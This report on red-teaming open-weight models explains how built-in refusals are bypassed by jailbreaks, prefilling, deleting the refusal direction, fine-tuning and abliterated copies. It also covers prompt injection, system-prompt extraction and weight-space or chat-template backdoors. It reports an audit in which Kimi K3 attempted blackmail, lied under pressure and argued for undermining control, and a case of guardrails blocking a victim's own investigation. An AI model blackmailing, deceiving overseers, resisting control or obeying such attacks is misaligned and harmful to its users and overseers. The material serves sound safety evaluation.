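# Red-Team Coverage for Open-Weight Models Deployed Without Provider Safeguards

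## What changes when a model's weights are public

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that hold whatever the model has learned. GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, Kimi K3.1 Pro from its rival Moonshot and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI are open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are closed because the weights stay on servers that the companies control, and customers send text in and get text back. Releasing the weights doesn't by itself make a model open source, since the standard definition also requires a training-data recipe. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with one. People can still run and modify a model without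 that recipe.

A model's safeguards against misuse are either built into its weights or run by the company that hosts it. Built-in safeguards come mainly from training the model to refuse harmful requests, and sometimes from removing hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Provider safeguards include input and output filters, monitoring, and bans on abusive accounts. When the weights are public, anyone who downloads them can alter the built-in safeguards and run the model without the provider safeguards.

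Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. For a language model, the typical attack is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response judged harmful. If 6 of 200 harmful requests get a harmful answer when asked plainly and 90 do when placed inside a jailbreak, the attack success rate is 45%, compared with 3% without the jailbreak. That figure applies only to one jailbreak, one set of requests and one configuration of the system, and another attack on the same model might score 5% or 95%. Testers therefore also consider coverage, the share of relevant combinations of attacker access, attack type, harm category and configuration that they have examined, because a low attack success rate is weak evidence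 of safety when coverage is low.

### One request on two machines

When someone asks a model on a hosted service to write ransomware, the request comes from an account, and the company may know who pays for it. An input filter, often a smaller model that only classifies text, scores the request and may block it. If the request passes, the main model should refuse it. If the model complies, an output filter checks the answer before it goes back to the user. If that filter misses it, the exchange is still in the company's logs, where monitoring can flag it later and staff can review the account and close it. For example, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it used the findings to strengthen its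 safeguards.

In a hypothetical example, if the input filter, the model's refusal training and the output filter each missed one harmful request in ten, and the misses were independent, one harmful request in a thousand would get a harmful answer. With refusal training alone, one in ten would. Real misses are probably correlated, since wording that gets past the filter may also get past the model's refusal training, so adding the filters would help less than in this example.

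When someone runs the same weights on a private machine, there is no account and no log that anyone else can open. There are no input or output filters unless the person running the model installs them, which someone who wants ransomware will not do. The only safeguard left is the model's refusal. Monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing AI models. A developer gives up that control permanently when it releases the weights.

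A developer can publish filters alongside the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools very valuable to release but trivial to disable. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* argues that bundled filters protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and that companies can build them into products. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards of open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". He is therefore right about determined attackers but somewhat too harsh about everyone else.

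Refusals trained into a model can remain after its weights are public, but they become easier to get around. The user can rewrite the model's standing instructions, alter the weights until it stops refusing, or just ask again. If a request has a 20% chance of getting through on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A hosted service would log those tries, but the provider has no record of them when the model runs on a private machine. When AISI tested the hacking skills of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, it occasionally declined a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out from a finished program how it functions), but a small number of repeat attempts got past the refusals.

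A good score against jailbreaks is weak evidence that a model will be safe when people run it on their own machines. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. It added that the result covered only attacks through prompts, and that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are.

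### Who runs the weights

Running an open-weight model on a private machine is the extreme case of deployment without provider safeguards. Most people who use these models never download them, and the safeguards that protect or restrict them depend on who hosts the model.

A developer can serve a model through its own products before releasing the weights. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its website, in its apps and through its API (the interface other companies' software uses to call a model), and promised the weights by 4 November 2026, as news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported at the launch. Until the weights came out, the model was not yet open in practice, because Moonshot could have filtered every request or withdrawn the model.

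Once a model's weights are public, any cloud company can rent out access to it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, lists several open models more than once in its data, with separate entries for the developer's service and for hosts such as Together and Fireworks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks alone processes over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, about twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. The paper takes the Fireworks figure from the company's own fundraising announcement. A third-party host sees the traffic and can filter it and ban accounts, but the host decides whether to do so. The developer's filters do not come with the weights, and a customer whom one host bans can try another.

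When people host a model themselves, no outside party is involved, but they need suitable hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around three trillion parameters and needs very powerful machines, so most people can't run it at home. This protection fades as smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes the group's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

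A red-team result for one way of serving a model does not automatically apply to others. A developer that tests through its own API with the filters on learns how safe the API is, but little about the weights it is about to publish.

### Why mistakes last

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI decisions to illustrate that releasing a model's weights is permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators then found that the new version was excessively sycophantic (it flattered users and agreed with them too readily) and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Everyone used GPT-4o through OpenAI's servers, so this took the bad version out of service. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, when Casper and colleagues wrote.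 They do not claim that gpt-oss had a comparable flaw, but if it had, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch.

The developer can release a patch but can't make anyone install it, and people who are misusing the flaw have the best reason to keep the old copy. The developer can also take down the download page, which AISI notes still slows the spread, and offer a safer replacement so that the old model becomes obsolete sooner, but neither step affects copies that people have already downloaded.

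The developer also learns little about what happens to those copies. Nobody monitors them centrally, and they pass from user to user, often across borders, with modifications at each stage, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for a harm. Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 results for "abliterated", the industry's term for a model edited so that it no longer refuses requests, though this is a count of search results, not distinct models. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security firm Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. His firm sells protection against such risks, but the number of search results does not suggest that he is far wrong.

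Mindgard's experience with Moonshot shows how little a warning to the developer can do once a model's weights are public. Mindgard's researchers spent a week jailbreaking Kimi 2.6, an earlier open-weight model, and obtained instructions for making explosives and chemical weapons, among other things. They told Moonshot but had not received a reply when CBS News published the story. A prompt and conscientious response would have helped users of Moonshot's own service but changed nothing for anyone who already had the weights.

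When researchers publish a new attack on a closed model, the developer can add a filter to block it the same week. Published weights stay as they were on the day of release, while attacks on them keep improving. The developer of an open-weight model therefore can't rely on fixing problems as they come up, which is a reasonable plan for a hosted service. Testing before an open release has to leave some margin for attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

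### How close the open models are

These changes matter more now that open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a composite index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lag longer.

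Other measures mostly give longer lags. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its own capability index, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On hacking skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which also uses an Epoch index, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. NIST estimates about four months for the same model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In July, AISI had put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. An undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models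 to questions they have seen. The true lag is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three, though all of these estimates are under a year.

AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar capabilities may circulate without the same safeguards. Sometimes little of that time seems to be left. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking skills, for fear of misuse. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 had developed working attacks on software vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts in the company's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos. This is one test, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3. The gap appears larger in longer operations. The security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete three of 13 multi-stage attack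 scenarios at least once, and GPT-6 Astra nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks that Irregular set it.

The marginal risk of a single release is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. This risk is smaller when many people already have a comparable model.

### What open weights are good for

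The properties that make these models hard to police are also why people want them. An organisation that hosts its own model sends no data to the developer, can adapt the model to its work, and need not worry that a provider will change or retire it. These models are often cheap as well. AISI estimates that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Some uses would hardly exist without such models. Mozilla, an advocate of open models, describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, even with no signal.

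Research, including safety research, also depends on open weights. Outsiders can study a closed model only through its outputs, but Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 let independent researchers examine the internals of a model near the frontier. Some of AISI's own work requires access to weights. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, conceded "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that openness lets more people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days that he doubted open weights would make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make this harder.

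Hugging Face provides the best case for using open-weight models defensively. When OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026, the company tried to investigate with closed Claude models, but their guardrails blocked the victim's own investigation because it looked like an attempted exploit. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, including GLM-5.2. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

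## Defining the attacker and the system under test

Before testing a model, red teamers have to decide which attacker they are simulating and what system they are attacking. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, which threat actors they have in mind and what they assume about them. Red teamers can't test the requirement that a model must not help with ransomware until they know whether the attacker types into a chat window or holds the weights. The attacker's access can greatly affect the results. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when the researchers wrote the opening of its answer.

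### What the attacker controls

A chat model reads one long text, which software assembles from labelled parts: a system prompt with the operator's standing instructions, the user's message, and a marker after which the model writes its response. Someone using an ordinary chat app writes only the user's message, while someone with the weights can write every part and also change the model.

| Access level | What the attacker can do | On a hosted service |
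|---|---|---|
| User prompt | Write messages and read the answers | Open to every user |
| System prompt | Replace the standing instructions | Usually withheld in chat apps, usually open to API customers |
| Start of the response | Write the first words of the answer, which the model then continues (prefilling) | Withheld in chat apps, but some APIs allow it |
| Activations | Read and change the model's intermediate calculations while it runs | Normally withheld |
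| Weights | Change the model itself, for example by further training | Normally withheld, though some providers offer fine-tuning on their own servers |
| Attached tools (possible at any level) | Give the model web search, code execution or reference documents | The provider picks the tools in its app, and API customers can often add their own |

Customers of a hosted API can often control more than the user prompt. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro in three ways, one using only the user prompt, one adding the system prompt and one adding a prefilled response. They ran all three through DeepSeek's official API, without using the weights directly. According to *Sockpuppetting* (2026), several other hosted providers offer prefilling, as does vLLM, a common program for running open models.

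Activations are the numbers a model computes to predict the next word of a text. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) summarises earlier research, which found that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in these numbers, and that deleting that direction turns refusal off. An attacker needs to run the model to do this, but doesn't need to train it.

Access to the weights can mean reading them or changing them, and papers differ on which they assume. *Sockpuppetting* assumes an attacker who may hold the weights and use them to compute better attack text, but who can't fine-tune the model. Real attackers who have downloaded a model can fine-tune it if they have the hardware, so a test under this assumption omits their strongest attack.

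Tools matter because they can let a model help with subjects it didn't learn about in training. Casper and colleagues describe a model whose developers had kept material on biological threats out of its training. It could still answer questions on the subject when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer, which a test without tools would have missed.

### What the attacker can spend

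An attacker's access determines which attacks are possible, and their money, time and skill determine which of those they can carry out. NIST's draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) states that misuse risk in general depends partly on the motivations, resources and constraints of the people involved. For an open-weight model, it is useful to consider a novice with only a few minutes, a skilled individual with a modest budget, and a group with millions of dollars' worth of computing power.

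A novice can already carry out some effective attacks. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine estimate that the attack using only the user prompt took about 15 minutes of effort, the one that also used the system prompt about 45, and the one with prefilling about 150. Each worked on nearly every harmful request. The 15-minute attack reused, without changes, a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. These are one research group's estimates of its own effort, and a real novice might take longer on the other two attacks, but copying a posted jailbreak takes no skill.

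A skilled individual can also change the weights. Casper and colleagues note that even when a model withstands thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are less sure how hard it is to obtain suitable training data, which could be the main obstacle in a field such as biology. Costs also rise with model size, and an individual would have to rent a good deal of hardware to fine-tune a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

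A group with millions of dollars could hire specialists, collect data that isn't public and train the model for weeks on one dangerous task. That budget is a planning assumption, not a measured price for any particular attack. NIST warns that testers may be unable to simulate an attacker's time, infrastructure or niche expertise, and that a realistic simulation may be too dangerous or unethical to attempt. A team that spent two weeks and a few thousand dollars should report that it simulated a skilled individual, even if it was trying to simulate a state.

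With open weights, these attacker tiers don't stay separate for long. Removing a model's refusals takes some skill the first time, but the person who does it can then upload the result for novices to download. The thousands of search results for "abliterated" on Hugging Face suggest that this is routine. So testers shouldn't assume that novices are limited to prompts. A reasonable default for an open release is to assume that novices will soon be able to use any change to the weights that a skilled individual can make with modest resources. But downloading a modified model doesn't give a novice the judgement to tell a good answer from a bad one, and how much that matters depends on the kind of harm.

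### Misusing a model and attacking someone else's

So far the attacker has been a person who wants the model's help with something harmful. If this person runs the weights privately, they are also the operator and have no wish to defend anything. Another kind of attacker targets a system that someone else runs, such as a company's customer-service assistant, to extract its secrets or control its actions.

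Jailbreaking and prompt injection call for different tests. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes the two. Prompt injection means getting a model or an application to treat text that the attacker controls as instructions. If an assistant obeys a command hidden in an incoming email, that is prompt injection, even if the command is harmless.

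*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) tests whether an attacker can extract a secret that the defender, an application owner, has put in the system prompt. The attacker is a user who can send any messages but can't access the weights. The attack succeeds when the exact secret appears in a response. The scope statement excludes jailbreaks that elicit harmful content, so the results are useful to the application owner but don't show a developer whether the model would help someone make a nerve agent.

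Public weights can help outsiders too. In the scenario of *One Leak Away* (2025), a company fine-tunes a public model on private data and deploys the result. The attacker can't query the deployed model while preparing the attack, but has full knowledge of the public original and uses it to write jailbreaks meant to work on the company's version. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) considers an attacker who alters a model's weights and gets the altered file into a channel other people download from, perhaps through a hijacked publishing account, so that the people who run the model are the victims. Someone who strips the refusals from a private copy has the same access to the weights, but testers would check for harmful answers in that case, and for hidden behaviour and doubtful file origins when the altered file is passed on to others.

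An average safety score can hide which kind of attack a model is weak against. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from Superagent.sh, scored four models on refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, resistance to prompt injection, protection of secrets, and faithfulness to source documents. It converted each benchmark result so that higher meant safer, averaged the results within each area, and then averaged the five areas with equal weight into a score from 0 to 100. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 78.9 and the closed Claude Opus 4.8 got 95.0, a gap of 16 points. On refusal and jailbreaks alone, the two areas that concern misuse by the user, the gap is about 10 points. The overall gap is wider largely because of prompt injection, where DeepSeek scored 59 and Claude 100. That weakness is serious for a company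 building an assistant but matters little to a user who wants the model to misbehave.

### How the configuration changes the result

The system under test is the model plus everything between it and the tester, including any API filters. Other settings can also change the result.

The host is the most obvious part of the system to specify. Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on its own service on 16 July 2026, eleven days before releasing the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint team from the British institute and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model's hacking skills in that period. Because of the hosting setup, the team ran only some of its tests. Its overall estimate for K3 rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models. UK AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as other open models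 once the weights were out. For the American closed models in the comparison, the joint team had system-level safeguards switched off to measure the most these models could do. This is the right comparison for capability, but it doesn't describe what an ordinary customer of those services would get.

The chat template is the code that assembles the labelled parts into one text. It usually comes with the model, and anyone who runs the model can edit it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) compares models in their base configuration, with a safety-minded system prompt, with a safety-minded template, and with both. Using both raised refusals of malicious requests by 12.5% on average, without causing any refusals of harmless ones. A company could adopt these settings in an afternoon, but a person who wants harmful answers would leave them out, so a misuse test that includes them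 overstates how often the model would refuse that person.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Casper and colleagues list it among the changes known to impair safety, along with pruning (deleting parts of a model) and merging models. Many people who run models at home use quantized copies, and testers can't assume that a result for the original file applies to those copies.

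Many recent models can write out a chain of thought before they answer, and users can often turn this off. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* examines four such open models and concludes that they can decide to refuse at any point in the chain. For some prompts, in models trained on a larger model's outputs, two opening sentences with similar meanings led to entirely different outcomes. Turning reasoning off removes the stage at which some of these decisions happen, which could make a model more or less safe.

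An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine can also read its chain of thought. Superagent.sh found cases in which a model refused in its visible answer but worked through the forbidden material in its reasoning. A grader who sees only the answer would count these cases as refusals, but for an open-weight model they should count as failures.

### The Kimi K3 audit

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) ran the same tests on Kimi K3 in two configurations. In the first, Moonshot hosted the model with reasoning on and the provider's filter active. In the second, the American company Together hosted the official weights in a 4-bit format, with reasoning off and no upstream filter.

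| Result for Kimi K3 | Moonshot, reasoning on, filter on | Together, reasoning off, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty under pressure (1 is best) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Persuasion attempts on "undermining control" topics | 7% | 95% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Refusal of unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |

A reader who saw only one column would get the wrong idea of the other. Agarwal concludes that auditors should report the spread, which seems right. But he also attributes the changes in honesty and blackmail to the reasoning mode, and the change in refusals of harmless requests to the filter. His design can't separate these causes, because the host, the filter and the reasoning mode all changed at once. He also left sampling settings, which control the randomness of answers, at each provider's default, and those may differ. The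 table would show 4% and about 24% if the filter had blocked most of the runs in which K3 would have attempted blackmail, but it could show the same numbers if reasoning had made K3 behave better.

The claim about refusals has some independent support. Moonshot's service returned empty answers to most of the harmless prompts, which suggests a filter. But a reasoning model can also return an empty answer if it reaches its token limit while thinking, so even this evidence needs to be checked against the logs.

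A third configuration, Together's copy with reasoning on and still no filter, would have helped a great deal. It would differ from the second only in reasoning mode. It also matters most for an open release, since people with their own copy can drop the filter and keep the reasoning. Agarwal acknowledges that neither of his configurations shows the worst the model can do. The audit has one author and 100 episodes per scenario in each configuration, and some figures in its appendix don't match the text, so its percentages are better read as an illustration of how much configuration can matter than as settled facts about K3.

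### Whose refusal counts

Testers who can't avoid a provider's filter can at least keep its blocks out of the model's score. The Ubicloud study excludes prompts that the provider blocked before they reached the model, and reports them separately. It did this for three prompts to Kimi K2.6.

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful prompts. The provider's filter blocks 40, and the model refuses 30 of the remaining 60 and answers the other 30. The service as a whole stopped 70% of the prompts, but the model itself refused only 50% of those it received. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filter, so the 70% figure does not apply to them.

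The 50% is an estimate of how often the weights would refuse across all 100 prompts. Filters tend to block the most blatant requests, which the model might also have refused. If it would have refused all 40 blocked prompts, its true refusal rate is 70%; if it would have refused none of them, the rate is 30%. Finding the true rate requires running all 100 prompts on the weights with no filter. When a filter blocks nearly everything, the rule leaves too few prompts for a reliable estimate. Moonshot's service returned empty answers to 93.1% of the questions in Agarwal's biology test, so the rule would leave about 88 of 1,273.

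Blocked prompts also distort measures of knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the closed models that Agarwal tested for comparison, scored 26.4% on the same biology questions, about what guessing among four options would give. The provider had blocked 757 of the questions, and the model scored 65.1% on the 516 that reached it. A developer that counted blocked questions as wrong answers when testing its own model before release would publish the weights believing that the model knew almost nothing about hazardous biology.

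A protected service isn't comparable with bare weights, even when blocked prompts are excluded. In a second round, Ubicloud's testers used an agent driven by the open model GLM-5.2 to invent about a dozen attacks for each model in each area and adapt them as it went. They counted an attack as successful if it worked again on a second run, survived a review for false positives and was serious enough to report. Claude's score fell by 5 points, and the three open models' scores fell by 36 to 44. But Claude ran on Anthropic's service with its safety layer in place, while the open models ran on services with much less protection. The study suggests that this layer explains most of the gap, but labels this as interpretation. It also proposes adding guardrails to open models as a next step, so its sponsors have some interest in that explanation. With a dozen attacks per area, one success moves a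 model's score in that area by about 8 points.

### What a test report must state

Readers can judge what a red-team result applies to only if the report on it gives these settings:

- the exact model version, where the file came from, and any quantization or other change to the weights
- the host, the serving software and the dates of testing
- every filter between the tester and the model, and whether it was on
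- the system prompt and the chat template
- the reasoning mode, the limit on response length, and whether graders read the chain of thought
- the sampling settings and the number of attempts at each request
- any tools or documents that the model could use
- the access levels that the testers used, and those they left out
- the testers' skill, hours and budget, and any public attacks or modified copies they started from
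- whether the simulated attacker misuses the model or attacks someone else's system, and what counts as success
- the number of prompts that the testers sent, that the provider blocked, that came back empty, that the model refused and that it answered

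## Which kinds of harm to test first

Testers can't count on fixing an open-weight model after its release, but their time is limited and specialists in fields such as biology are scarce. Testers therefore have to decide which harms to test first.

### Four criteria

Severity is how bad the worst plausible incident would be. It is the easiest criterion to apply, but used alone, it would rank nuclear weapons first for every model, even one that only generates images.

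Testers also need to estimate the model's marginal risk, which is how much it would add to what an attacker can already do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models. The choice of baseline matters because a model may give much better help than a web search but no better than an open-weight model that people downloaded last year. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones, so any score for marginal risk is partly a guess.

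A third consideration is whether anyone can still stop the harm after release. The developer can't, but banks can block payments, software companies can fix the security flaws hackers use, and police can notice someone buying chemicals. But when someone makes abuse images on a private machine, hardly anyone else can notice.

Finally, a test is more useful when the developer can respond to a bad result by fixing the model, and changing the weights may reduce some harms. Stephen Casper, that paper's lead author, reports in a talk that removing hazardous biology from the training data works well. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* puts the gain in resistance to tampering at about ten times that of earlier defences, which developers added after the main training and which usually failed within a few dozen, or at most a couple of hundred, steps of hostile fine-tuning. But whether a harm can be fixed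 should only break ties. Otherwise testers would neglect severe harms that have no technical fix, which are the ones where the developer most needs to know whether to withhold the weights.

### A worked ranking

The scores below are illustrative judgements for a large text model near the open frontier, used through chat without tools. Severity runs from 1 (losses that victims usually recover from) through 2 (death or lasting harm to one person) and 3 (dozens of deaths, or a breakdown of essential services) to 4 (thousands of deaths). Added help runs from 0 to 3, and testers should enter the highest plausible value until someone has measured it. The third factor runs from 1, where outsiders can usually stop or undo the harm, to 3, where they rarely can. A category's score is the product of the three numbers, so it is zero if the model adds no help.

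| Harm | Severity | Added help | Hard to stop | Score | Can a change to the weights reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 | Partly |
| Offensive cyber operations | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | Hardly |
| Self-harm and other harm to the user | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 | Yes, for most users |
| Terrorism with conventional weapons | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | Hardly |
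| Sexual abuse text | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Partly |
| Fraud and harassment | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Hardly |

The order of the top two categories depends on a disputed number, the rating for how much a new model adds. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that OpenAI found gpt-oss-120b only 1.2 percentage points behind its closed frontier model on practical biology questions, but that other open models of the time performed comparably. If a tester concludes from this that a new model adds less, and enters 2 instead of 3, these weapons score 16 and rank below cyber operations. Both categories therefore need expert attention. Among the weapons, biological and chemical should be tested before nuclear, because a chat model can't supply the material a nuclear weapon requires.

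Cyber operations score lower on severity, since victims can often restore their systems and repair the flaw. But attacking software takes largely the same skills as writing and fixing it, so a developer that left those skills out of the training data would have a model that few programmers wanted to use.

Self-harm and terrorism tie at 12, and the fourth criterion puts self-harm ahead. A person in crisis usually isn't trying to defeat the model's safeguards, so training it to respond well protects them even when it runs on their own laptop, whereas a terrorist can remove that training. The person in crisis loses this protection if they are using a copy without refusals. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hunter, a scientist at the research centre NCITE, describes the bubbly enthusiasm of some of these copies' responses to a plan to build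 a bomb, and worries about how such encouragement would affect someone with no other social connection. He was talking about violence towards others, but the concern seems to apply equally to self-harm.

Terrorism gets a 3 for severity because conventional attacks can kill dozens of people. In November 2025 a car bomb near the Red Fort in New Delhi killed at least a dozen. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (The National, 2026) reports that an engineer linked to the plot had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives. ChatGPT is a closed service, so the case shows that attackers use such help but doesn't show that open weights add to it.

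### Small models, image models and agents

The ranking changes with the kind of model.

| Harm | Large text model | Small text model | Image model | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 24 | 8 | 0 | 24 |
| Offensive cyber operations | 18 | 6 | 0 | 27 |
| Self-harm and other harm to the user | 12 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Terrorism with conventional weapons | 12 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
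| Sexual abuse text or imagery | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Fraud and harassment | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

For the small model, added help falls from 3 to 1 in the two most technical categories and the other scores stay the same, so self-harm and terrorism now come first. A small model can still give plausible advice on simpler subjects, and far more people can run it. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* describes a modified model, small enough to run on a phone, that answered a request for advice on training a child to become a terrorist. Testers should still check the low score for weapons. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that British researchers got a modified Alibaba model on a laptop to compile material on producing a biological toxin, although the material may not have worked.

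An image model doesn't help with a cyberattack, but it can produce sexual images of real people, including children, that would otherwise take skill to fake. The rating for added help with abuse material therefore rises from 1 to 3, which brings the score to 18. This harm is already common. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against such material, which has observed that perpetrators favour open models because they run offline and leave few opportunities for moderation or detection. In many countries, creating such material is a crime even for a test, so testers can instead inspect the training data and check whether the model produces sexual images of adults.

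An agent that can run code and use the internet can carry out the steps of a cyberattack for the attacker. It can try many targets at once, faster than defenders respond. This raises the "hard to stop" score for cyber operations from 2 to 3 and moves the category to the top. Fraud also rises a little because an agent can write to thousands of victims and handle their replies.

### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

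Terrorism is the category with the most detailed recent evidence on both original models and copies with their refusals removed. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published this evidence in two editions of a benchmark in 2026.

The first edition, in July, was a pilot with 27 models and almost 2,500 prompts. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no jailbreak. Graders found that about a third of responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) also reports that models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content, so a grader who read only the first sentence would have counted those as refusals. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only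 about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms.

For the larger second edition, in October, the organisation tested 162 models and ranked 134. It put 627 requests to each model, apparently about 209 questions in three versions. According to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, the user openly declares a terrorist purpose in one version, presents the request as a covert operation in another, and claims to be a safety researcher in the third. A model's score, from 0 to 100, measures how consistently it refused, with more weight on more severe subjects. A model fails if it scores below 90 or gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Under that rule, 81 models failed and 51 others gave some useful advice. Only two models, both from Anthropic, passed, and The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist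 attacks* (2026) calls those passes provisional.

The failure rule is strict, and its result depends on how many questions the test contains. Suppose a model has a 99.5% chance of refusing each mass-casualty request, independently of the others, and the test has 200 of them. The chance that it answers at least one, and so fails, is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Strictness makes sense here because one good answer could be enough to enable mass casualties. But a longer test would fail more models even if none had become worse, so the scores are better for comparing models.

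The user's stated purpose made a large difference. Models gave a usable response to just under 2% of requests when the user claimed to be a terrorist, and to 16.9% when the user claimed, without proof, to be a safety researcher. In the pilot, changing the stated purpose to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. The two editions used different models and requests, so the lower figures in October don't show that models improved. But both editions suggest that a test in which the user always announces bad intentions will make a model look safer than it is. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, told The National that a model that refuses the terrorist and answers the researcher "has not been made safe."

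Removing refusals had a larger effect than any change of wording. All 13 modified models in the second edition failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 originally and about 3 with its refusals removed. The original Falcon3-7B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, scored 99. When a self-declared terrorist asked for help making a fake charity look legitimate, it refused and suggested volunteering for a real one. The modified copy listed 12 tactics. In the pilot, two modified models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

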